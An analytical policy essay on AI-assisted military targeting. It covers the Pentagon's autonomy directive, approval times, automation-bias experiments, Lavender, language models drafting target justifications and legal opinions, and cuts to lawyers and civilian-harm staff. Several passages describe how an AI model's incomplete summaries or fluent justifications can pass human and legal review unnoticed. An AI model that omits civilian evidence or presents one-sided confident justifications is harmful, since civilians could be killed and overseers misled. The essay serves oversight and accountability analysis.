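| Armed drone that points out possible targets to an operator, who chooses | Yes, without senior review |
| Unarmed drone that marks vehicles in its video | No |
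| Planning platform that ranks targets for a commander | Apparently not |

The last row depends on what counts as a weapon system, because the directive excludes anything that isn't one. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons plus the related equipment, services and people needed to use them, so Maven arguably counts as related equipment. But people who want the directive to cover such platforms generally assume that the Pentagon would have to change the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, and says this would require a new definition. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for 2027 would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the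 Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change".

Under the directive, an operator has selected a target only if they chose an individual object or a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks rather than a model of tank. This distinction would be useful for planning software too. By that test, a commander who approves 20 named radar sites has selected them, but one who approves "all radars in the sector" and leaves software to fill in the list has not.

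The Senate's defense bill would bar the military from planning attacks with AI unless the planning includes "appropriate levels of human judgment." NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't describe what that judgment would look like, so it would give the directive's vague phrase the force of law.

Other governments are no more specific. According to The Cove, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight," NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care," and 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control." "Meaningful" sounds stricter than "appropriate" because it suggests a token approval would fail. None of these phrases includes a test an inspector could use to tell a token approval from a real one.

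### Answering for a strike, stopping it and checking it

Requiring a commander's approval can identify a person who answers for the strike, give that person a chance to stop it, and add an independent check of the facts, in which someone compares the target with evidence from outside the target's file. People tend to assume that a signature provides all three.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. They were 20 hours into a firefight when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a gunshot and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

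Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. He could also have told his men to hold their fire. But the platoon had no check that could expose the mistake. The intercepts were separate evidence that the enemy was near, but they may not have shown where. The snipers and the machine gunners were probably looking at the same movement, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

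Ramos's story involved no AI. He concludes that people must keep the decision to kill in close combat, because software calculates and doesn't judge. But in his story an experienced leader with good information used his judgment and was still wrong, which supports a slightly different conclusion. Ramos accepts that software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The leader most needed a reason to doubt his information, whether from a person or a machine.

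Accountability can also fall on someone other than the approver. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six other employees for their part in preparing the target. That seems fair, because the error began with them. The discipline also suggests that the officers who approved the strike had little chance of finding the error from what they saw.

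To hold anyone accountable for a strike, investigators need a record of what the approver relied on. The Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS says responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command." Airwars complains that the military often can't say which tools those people used. The family of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student killed in Iraq in 2024, got an admission, but if the software was at fault, nobody could use that admission to correct it.

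### Seventy-two seconds

How much an approver can check depends on how much time they have. By 2024 the stated goal of the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Kevin Baker calculates in Artificial Bureaucracy that this is one decision every 3.6 seconds for the whole team. If 20 people share the work, each person has 72 seconds per decision.

That figure holds only if all 20 people work without a break and only one of them looks at each target. If 16 prepare the targets and four approve them, each approver handles 250 an hour and has about 14 seconds per target. A single approver would have 3.6 seconds.

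At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, an officer can read about 290 words in 72 seconds. They could instead use the time to check whether the aimpoint is on the right building in the photograph, how old the photograph is, and whether the collateral damage estimate falls within their authority. Software can check for overlap with the no-strike list almost instantly. These checks are worth making because they would catch a misplaced marker or a file sent to the wrong officer.

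The checks an officer can make in 72 seconds mostly test whether the file is consistent with itself and with the databases it draws on. The officer can't read forty reports in that time, or ask an analyst in another headquarters why a building has a military code. There might be just enough time to look up the coordinates on a public map, but classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so the officer would probably have to move to another computer.

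The goal of 1,000 an hour came from an exercise, and no public figures show that any staff reached it in combat. In the first 96 hours of the Iran war, US forces struck about 21 targets an hour. At that rate, 20 people could spend a total of about 58 minutes on each target. The public doesn't know how many officers approved strikes in Iran or how long they took, so neither 72 seconds nor 58 minutes measures what happened. The Pentagon could show how long approvals took by publishing the times from the platform's logs, if it keeps them.

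### Twenty seconds with Lavender

The best-known testimony about very short checks comes from six Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed them for an April 2024 report in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a machine-learning system that used data about people in Gaza to score them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. His report doesn't describe Lavender as a language model. The officers said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

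One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was a man. According to Abraham's sources, the army had earlier checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct.

If that rate held for the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked wrongly. Checking a target's sex could catch an error only if the target was a woman. It wouldn't help with a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited a militant's phone. The officer could still stop each strike, but he was checking for only one kind of mistake.

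At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts. At an hour each, 100 officers working the same shifts would need about a month. An army of Israel's size could therefore have spent longer on each name, but doing so would have slowed the bombing or taken officers away from other work.

The Israeli army disputed the account. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definitions.

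The rule and the testimony don't necessarily contradict each other, because officers can skip an independent examination that the army requires. The accounts of six anonymous officers can't show how common this was. To refute them, the army would have to show how long the examinations took and how many targets the analysts rejected, and its statement included neither figure.

### Experiments on deference to machines

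Even an officer with enough time may accept a machine's advice too readily. Psychologists have tested this with simulated military tasks, although usually on civilians or students.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two such experiments for *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a quick series of pictures, each with a symbol for enemy or civilian, and then one of the pictures again without its symbol. They had to remember which symbol it had carried and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually changed their answers. About 70% of their first answers were right, but only about half of their final ones were.

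The experimenters had urged the participants to treat the decisions as real, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But the participants couldn't look at the marked pictures again, and it made some sense to believe a robot that might have seen them better. A targeting officer can often reopen the image, so the experiment more closely matches the situation of an approver who has no time to do so.

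Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft, then received advice from a human or an AI and could change their answers. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, had the task of updating Directive 3000.09 in 2022, according to NOTUS.

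This result complicates the usual call for more training, because a short introduction to AI could move an officer from distrust to overconfidence. Training would probably do more good if it showed officers the particular mistakes their own system makes.

An older and smaller experiment is the most relevant to language models. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira and colleagues had 18 people use software to match enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. Some versions of the software only organized the information, while others recommended a match. All versions saved time when they were right. When a generally reliable version made a mistake, people's accuracy fell more if it had recommended a match than if it had only organized the information.

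The sample was only 18 people, and none of them was deciding on a real strike. Still, the finding suggests that an officer should be warier of a good system that recommends a target than of an equally good one that lays out the reports. It also means that better models won't automatically make approval safer. People who use a model that is wrong in one case out of ten see mistakes regularly and learn to look for them. If the model is wrong in only one case out of 500, an officer who approves 50 targets a day may go ten working days between errors and be out of practice when the next one occurs.

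### Whether faster software gives people time to judge

Many officers expect software to improve human judgment by taking over routine work. It could also let approvers consider information from reports that would otherwise go unread. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Project Maven, said analysts were spending 80% of their time on mundane tasks. Joseph Votel, the former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose he favors AI in target selection because it can process large amounts of data much faster than people can.

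This is a good argument, provided that the number of targets stays about the same. By Shanahan's estimate, an analyst on a ten-hour shift had two hours left for thinking. Software that did all the mundane work would give the analyst ten hours, or five times as much. But if 20 people do the work of 2,000, as in the Scarlet Dragon comparison, each handles 100 times as many targets. Five times the thinking time spread over 100 times the targets is one-twentieth as much per target. (The two figures come from different jobs, so this shows only how the gain can disappear.)

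Michael Kurilla, the general who started Scarlet Dragon and later led Central Command, wanted to know whether software could give a small team the targeting capacity of a whole theater. Baker says each exercise measured how fast the team could get from detection to decision. An exercise meant to show that AI frees people to judge would instead have held the number of targets constant and counted how many planted errors the team found with and without the software.

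Competition also pushes commanders to use the saved time on more targets. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told ABC 17 News that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders must observe, decide and act. If an enemy might move its launchers in ten minutes, an officer who spends nine of them checking a file may lose the target.

Lt. Col. John Fyfe's study of the British-led shifts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows officers deliberately using approval to slow the operation. He wrote that the British officers had "a very positive dampening effect" on a sometimes chaotic pace. He found that on numerous occasions the British officer in charge kept the operation from moving too fast.

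Those shifts' good safety record may owe as much to their stricter rules of engagement as to slower approval. Fyfe's account still shows that a useful approver needs the standing to make others wait while reconsidering a strike, as the British officers could with their American colleagues. Software can't give an officer that standing, and an officer evaluated on targets per hour may not have it.

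Critics doubt that approval usually works this way. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says in *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that militaries are "offloading life and death decisions to flawed technologies." Hegseth says that humans make the decisions, but Baker points out that people use "decision" in two senses. In "1,000 decisions an hour," it means a target that the system has scored and passed along. In ordinary speech, it means a choice that a person makes and can be held to. Hegseth could therefore be right that an officer approved every strike, even if AI Now is right that the choice was largely settled before the officer saw it.

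At a hearing on September 16, 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They said people have less time to intervene as AI takes on more of the work of identifying and recommending targets. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, according to the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

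Two of those organizations campaign for limits on autonomous weapons, so their position was predictable. But their warning covered software that only makes recommendations as well as weapons that fire by themselves. Current US policy is weakest on such software, since Directive 3000.09 sets detailed testing rules for an armed drone that points out targets but apparently none for a platform that ranks hundreds of them.

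### When a language model writes the justification

A language model can add written reasons for attacking each target. An older database would show an officer a code for "radar site" and a position. A model can write that the radar warns the coastal missile batteries, that it transmitted on Tuesday, and that bombers will cross its sector tomorrow night. The officer can question these claims, and in that sense the approval can be better informed.

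The paragraph can also make approval easier without making it better informed. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) by having people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI's help. People were more likely to accept the AI's recommendations when it explained them, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

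Explanations don't always have this effect. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind agreement when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Likewise, an officer with 72 seconds will probably check a reference that opens in one click and skip one that takes ten minutes.

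Together, the two studies suggest that a justification helps if it makes mistakes easier to find, though neither study involved commanders or targets. Suppose the model's justification reads, "This radar is a critical part of the coastal air defenses and meets the commander's priorities." The officer can only agree or disagree. Suppose it instead reads, "The radar last transmitted on Tuesday (report 12). Report 31 mentions a clinic next door. The latest image is 40 days old." The officer can open report 31 and hold the strike until somebody has looked for the clinic.

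The more useful version is also more likely to slow the officer down, so a headquarters that judges its software by speed may choose the less useful one. Neither version helps if the model missed report 31.

Fluent writing also removes a clue about how much is known. When an analyst knew little about a site, the entry was often short or awkward, and an experienced commander might notice. A language model can write an equally confident paragraph from one old database record or from forty recent reports. Software designers could partly make up for this by showing how many independent sources support each claim and when the newest one is from. For the school in Minab, such a display might have shown a single database record that nobody had updated since at least 2013.

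## What a military lawyer's review guarantees

Before a commander approves a strike, a judge advocate normally advises on whether it would be lawful. Defenders of current practice cite this review as a safeguard separate from the commander's approval. But the lawyer applies the law to the facts in the target package, so the advice can be legally correct even when the package describes the wrong building.

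### The three legal tests

Suppose the staff want to bomb a radar on the roof of an apartment block. The lawyer must decide whether the radar is a *military objective*. According to the 2009 Joint Staff briefing that Manes submitted to a court, an object qualifies if it contributes to the enemy's ability to fight or sustain the war and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

An object can contribute to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. A radar qualifies by nature. A hill may qualify by its location, a hotel by its purpose if the enemy is about to turn it into a barracks, and a school by its use if troops are firing from the windows. Past use doesn't count, so a barracks that became a school ten years ago is a civilian building, even if a database still lists it as a barracks.

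The American test for what counts as a military target is broader than the one in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most countries have joined but the United States has not. The treaty requires a target to make an "effective contribution to military action," which many lawyers think excludes things that only help pay for a war, such as oil exports. A US lawyer could therefore accept an oil terminal as a target when an allied lawyer would reject it on the same facts.

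Under the rule of *proportionality*, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage, and no table converts one into the other. Suppose the staff expect 10 casualties in the apartment block. If the radar would expose a large force of bombers tonight, a commander might reasonably accept them. If the bombers have already switched to a route the radar can't see, destroying the radar gains much less, and the same 10 casualties may be excessive. Huntley writes that a lawyer can offer "merely a guess" without understanding the commander's objectives and how the staff chose the weapon.

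The attackers must also take *feasible precautions*, which are practical steps to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. This duty applies even when the expected harm isn't excessive. If the staff expect 10 civilian casualties at night but 3 by day, and a daytime attack would work as well without extra risk to the crew, the lawyer should advise against the night attack.

### From weeks to minutes

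The tests are the same for every strike, but the lawyer's time and information vary enormously.

In deliberate targeting, the lawyer sits on a board with planners, intelligence analysts, logisticians and others. In the Joint Staff briefing's sequence, after someone nominates a target, the staff first check whether the file is complete and whether the intelligence supports the nomination. They then review whether the attack would be legal and would further the commander's objectives. The lawyer therefore reads a file that intelligence reviewers have already accepted. This saves time, since there is little point in debating the law on an unidentified building, but it also makes the identification look settled.

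A deliberate review can take weeks or months. If the file on a radar site contains only one old report, the lawyer can ask for more evidence. The staff can then watch the site, request new images or choose from a wider range of weapons.

A dynamic strike may leave only hours or minutes for legal review. The lawyer works in a strike cell that operates around the clock, with whatever intelligence and weapons are available. Huntley, who advised on such strikes between 2006 and 2016, wrote in 2022 that they had made up the vast majority of US targeting over the previous two decades, so quick review was normal.

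Huntley often contributed by asking questions, such as how recently a report had been collected and what connected a person to the enemy. He asked analysts for "specific and articulable facts," and found that having them explain their reasoning exposed gaps in the intelligence. A lawyer has to attend the planning meetings and sit on the operations floor to ask these questions in time. Huntley thinks a lawyer who waits in an office for others to bring questions has failed.

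Troops can also call for a strike in self-defense against someone who is attacking them or has shown hostile intent through some action that points to an imminent attack. The highest-ranking person on the ground can sometimes order a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval. A lawyer is usually in the operations center that coordinates the aircraft, but has to rely on what the troops report.

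Hostile intent is open to interpretation. A former officer told the *New York Times* that, under a broad reading, even a car driving miles from friendly forces could qualify. Huntley says he would have wanted more evidence, such as an intercepted call showing that the occupants were fighters on their way to an attack. The *Times* also reported accusations that some strike cells labeled attacks as self-defense to avoid the stricter rules. If they did, the people who wanted the strike also chose how much review it would get.

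| Type of strike | Time for review | Information | Where the lawyer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Weeks or months | The staff can collect more | On the targeting board |
| Dynamic | Hours or minutes | Mostly what is at hand | In the strike cell |
| Self-defense | Often minutes | Reports from troops under threat | In the operations center, away from the troops |

In all three cases the lawyer advises and the commander decides. Judge advocates don't approve targets and can't veto them, and Huntley warns that having one present doesn't ensure that a strike is lawful. Their advice still has some force, because federal law lets a command's lawyer communicate directly with the lawyers of a higher command, and a commander who overrules an objection will find it harder to claim ignorance later. But none of this helps unless the lawyer notices a problem.

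### What the lawyer takes as given

The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, not on what investigators learn afterward. A commander who had good reason to believe that a school was a barracks may not have committed a crime by bombing it.

Crootof accepts that standard for criminal cases but argues that it leaves people harmed by accident without a remedy, and she wants a system to compensate them. Her argument depends on the distinction between a lawful decision and a correct one, which also matters here because a target can pass a competent legal review and still be the wrong building.

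Lawyers test the facts to some extent, because verifying the target is one of the precautions. Huntley worked with analysts to make sure the intelligence established an object's military use to "a reasonable certainty." But he also says that lawyers shouldn't substitute their own opinions for the experts'. In practice, a lawyer mostly checks whether the evidence in the file supports the conclusion. Three reports that a building is a barracks would pass that check even if they all came from the same ten-year-old record.

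A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers rely on the same source, as with the three reviewers who shared one outdated database. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 proposed targets, 20 are wrong. If two reviewers use separate sources and each catches 80% of the errors, about one wrong target (0.8 on average) stays on the list. If both read the same file and the errors come from its source, all 20 stay.

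Real files would probably contain a mixture of errors. Suppose 12 of the 20 errors are visible in the file, such as a photograph that doesn't show the building described, and the other eight come from outdated records. Two careful readers would reduce the 12 to about 0.5 but leave all eight errors from outdated records.

| Illustrative case | Wrong targets left, on average |
|---|---|
| Two independent reviews with separate sources | 0.8 |
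| Two reviews of the same file, all errors in its source | 20 |
| Two reviews of the same file, 12 visible errors and 8 in the source | 8.5 |
| The same, with a third reader of the file | 8.1 |
| The same two reviews, plus an outside source that exposes half of the source errors | 4.5 |

Adding a third signature removes less than half of one wrong target, while checking the outside source removes four. The commander and the lawyer normally work from the same package, so their reviews usually resemble the middle rows. Relying on the same package was the weakness in the Belgrade strike, and probably in Minab. A lawyer can do better by asking when somebody last looked at the building and refusing to accept the database as the answer.

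### Cuts to the offices that track civilians

Lawyers and commanders can weigh only the civilian harm that somebody has told them to expect. Huntley warns that casualties become more likely if the staff haven't already collected information on where civilians live and how they move. Since 2025 the Pentagon has removed most of the people who worked on this.

The first cuts came in March 2025. Ismay and Khan's *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* reported that officials had told two offices they would close. One handled policy on civilian harm, and the other, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, handled training and procedures.

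In WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026), one of the reporters who saw Hegseth's poll of top commanders explained that it gave three options for the program: cutting its staff by 65%, keeping only a small central office, or eliminating it. The commanders unanimously objected to gutting the program, but Hegseth went ahead anyway.

The center survived in name but shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). It also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Defense officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Allam reports that the civilian harm team at Central Command, which ran the war with Iran,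 went from ten people to one.

An AI assistant may help nine people read more reports, but it can't replace the records in the scrapped database. Wes Bryant, who led the center's harm assessments until the Pentagon pushed him out, told Turse that officials kept a remnant mostly so they could say they were following the law. He has reason to be bitter, but the Pentagon's own inspector general also found problems. DoD OIG (2026) examined whether the department had carried out the 133 actions in its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. ProPublica reports that the inspector general described the work as largely "inactive."

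In late August 2026 the Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians and injuring 243 in 2025, according to *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026). Those figures can't show the effect of the cuts, because the toll also depends on the amount of bombing, and they don't cover the Iran war. By then the Pentagon was considering partly restoring the civilian-protection program, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

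### Fewer lawyers and looser rules

In his first weeks in office, Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, calling them "roadblocks" to the president's orders, according to Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026). In its first year, the administration approved the temporary transfer of more than 600 judge advocates to the Justice Department to serve as immigration judges. It later lent dozens more to federal prosecutors.

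Hegseth's March 2026 memo, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), attributes "a shortage of critical judge advocate resources" in the fighting forces to military lawyers doing work that civilians could do. He told the services to leave matters such as real estate and patents to civilian lawyers and keep military lawyers on operations and the law of war. He gave them 45 days to report and six months to make changes.

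That division of labor seems sensible, and could put more lawyers in strike cells. Hegseth also told the services to preserve the lawyers' legal independence. In a video about the memo, quoted in *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (Olay, 2026), he said commanders need "agile, independent, dead-on legal advice." But he had authorized the transfers to the Justice Department, which made the shortage worse.

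Congress hasn't settled whether to keep military lawyers on military work. A House committee rejected a proposal to do so (Novelly, *House panel rejects bid to keep military lawyers focused on military work*, 2026). The Senate's defense bill would instead have the Government Accountability Office study how moving these lawyers into civilian roles affected morale and readiness (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, *Pentagon’s use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed*, 2026).

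Oversight of the lawyers has also moved closer to Hegseth. In 2025 he disbanded a 13-member independent panel on military justice that reported to Congress, according to Military Times (2026). In May 2026 he ordered a new panel, under the Pentagon's general counsel, that reports to him. Two months later Brig. Gen. Eric Widmar, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced that he would retire nearly a year early. He cited family reasons, according to *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026).

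Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, told Defense One that serving colleagues say nobody asks for their views on the legality of the Iran war or the strikes on boats. They say they receive opinions from the White House and have to implement them. His evidence is secondhand and concerns whole operations, so it doesn't show that strike cells worked without lawyers. Still, the firings could make a junior lawyer hesitate to object to a target, though nobody has measured whether they had that effect.

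Looser rules of engagement can change the result of a review even if the lawyer works as carefully as before. Current and former national security personnel told Allam that the administration had broadened the categories of targets and let lower-ranking people authorize lethal force. Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" in the Iran war, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets*. The three legal tests still apply, but rules of engagement are often stricter than the law. For instance, they may require a senior officer to approve any strike near homes. If the Pentagon drops that requirement, a lawyer has no rule to cite for sending the decision to a senior officer.

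The workload has also grown. CSIS says the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets in Iran was ten times what was possible before Maven. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the pace later settled at 300 to 500 a day. Reviewing 400 targets a day at 15 minutes each would take ten lawyers working ten-hour shifts. At an hour each, it would take 40 lawyers. The Pentagon hasn't said how many lawyers reviewed strikes in Iran or how long they spent.

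### Reports of AI judging whether a strike is legal

According to the *Guardian*, as relayed by The Decoder, Palantir's system uses "automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike." *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, states that the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to evaluate whether targeting is legal, but this may be based on the same report. Neither account describes the tool or shows that a lawyer used its output in a real strike.

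"Automated reasoning" could mean very different things. It could mean a fixed check in ordinary code that flags casualty estimates above an officer's limit. The military has used checks of this kind for years. It could also mean a language model that reads the package and drafts an opinion on whether 10 expected casualties would be excessive, which is a lawyer's job.

Palantir could probably build the second kind without much trouble, since Maven already has a language model that helps staff apply policies on sharing intelligence. That doesn't show that anyone has built it. The public evidence supports only the claim that some software is used in some legal checks.

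The risk is greater if one system supplies both the facts and the legal reasoning. In the earlier example, the summary of the walled compound omitted the report about the school. Suppose an officer then asks the same model whether a strike would be lawful. Working from its own summary, the model writes that the enemy uses the compound for military purposes, that no civilians are nearby and that a small bomb would be a sufficient precaution. A lawyer who checks this opinion against the summary finds no mistake, because the legal reasoning is sound.

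Tests of legal reasoning alone would not detect facts missing from a model's summaries. Suppose that a model reaches the right legal answer 99% of the time when the facts are right, but its summaries leave out civilians in 2% of files. At 400 targets a day, eight files would have that gap, and the model would probably approve most of them, even though the 99% score is accurate for files with the right facts.

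Using a different model for the legal step wouldn't solve the problem if it were given the same summary. It would need the original reports and an instruction to list any evidence of civilian use. Even then, it would miss a school that appeared in none of the reports.

Proportionality is even harder to test. RUSI says that if the military automates proportionality assessments, the senior officers who accept the risk must understand how accurate those assessments are. As with rankings of targets, testers could measure only how often the software agrees with experts. If two lawyers agree in 80% of cases and the software agrees with each of them just as often, the result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the software is right, especially if it makes the same mistake in hundreds of files.

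### Tools for overstretched lawyers

There is still a good case for giving lawyers some of this software. A tired lawyer may forget to ask how old an image is, and Huntley's questions are simple enough for software to apply to every file. It could show the age and number of the sources, find the relevant passage in a long set of rules, and flag when an analyst calls a building a barracks without giving a reason.

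Suppose a lawyer has ten hours to review 50 files, or 12 minutes for each. If a program flags the ten files with the oldest or thinnest evidence, the lawyer can spend 40 minutes on each of those and five on each of the others in the same ten hours. Forty minutes is enough time to call the analyst and look at a recent picture.

The other 40 files get less attention, so the lawyer needs to know how often the program fails to flag a bad one. Giving a sample of unflagged files a full review each month would help. If lawyers found serious gaps in five out of 100, they would know the five-minute reviews were too short.

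Asking a model to list gaps for the lawyer to investigate is much safer than asking it for a verdict. A lawyer may be tempted to simply sign a finished opinion of "lawful", especially if they have automation bias. Asking only for gaps also leaves people to weigh lives against military advantage.

### Reviewing a weapon and reviewing a strike

Besides checking whether individual attacks would be lawful, governments review new weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a member, but Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s.

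Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether a specific rule bans it, as one bans lasers designed to blind people. They also ask whether it would cause needless suffering and whether troops can aim it at a particular military target. A guided bomb can pass all three tests and still hit a school if somebody enters the school's coordinates, so the weapon review can't replace the review of a strike.

It is unclear whether software that recommends targets gets a weapon review. On a narrow reading, it is ordinary equipment, like a map, because it injures nobody by itself. On a broader reading, software is part of a method of warfare if it determines which 20 of 300 sites a commander considers. The broader reading makes more sense for a tool that can direct hundreds of strikes a day, though it would also cover some ordinary databases unless the Pentagon set a limit.

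There is no public evidence that Maven or its language models went through a legal weapon review, but the Pentagon rarely publishes such reviews, so one may have taken place. Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review for some autonomous weapons, but that is a separate process and apparently doesn't cover planning platforms.

A useful review of recommendation software would need different evidence than a review of a bomb. Testers can drop a bomb on a range and measure where it lands. For the software, they would have to find out how often it recommends a protected building as a target, under what conditions, and how many of those recommendations people catch. The Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of this testing, according to the Brennan Center.

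The reviewers would also have to decide when a software change requires a new review. A bomb stays much the same for years, but if lawyers had reviewed Maven, including Claude, at the start of 2026, the system would have been different by September.
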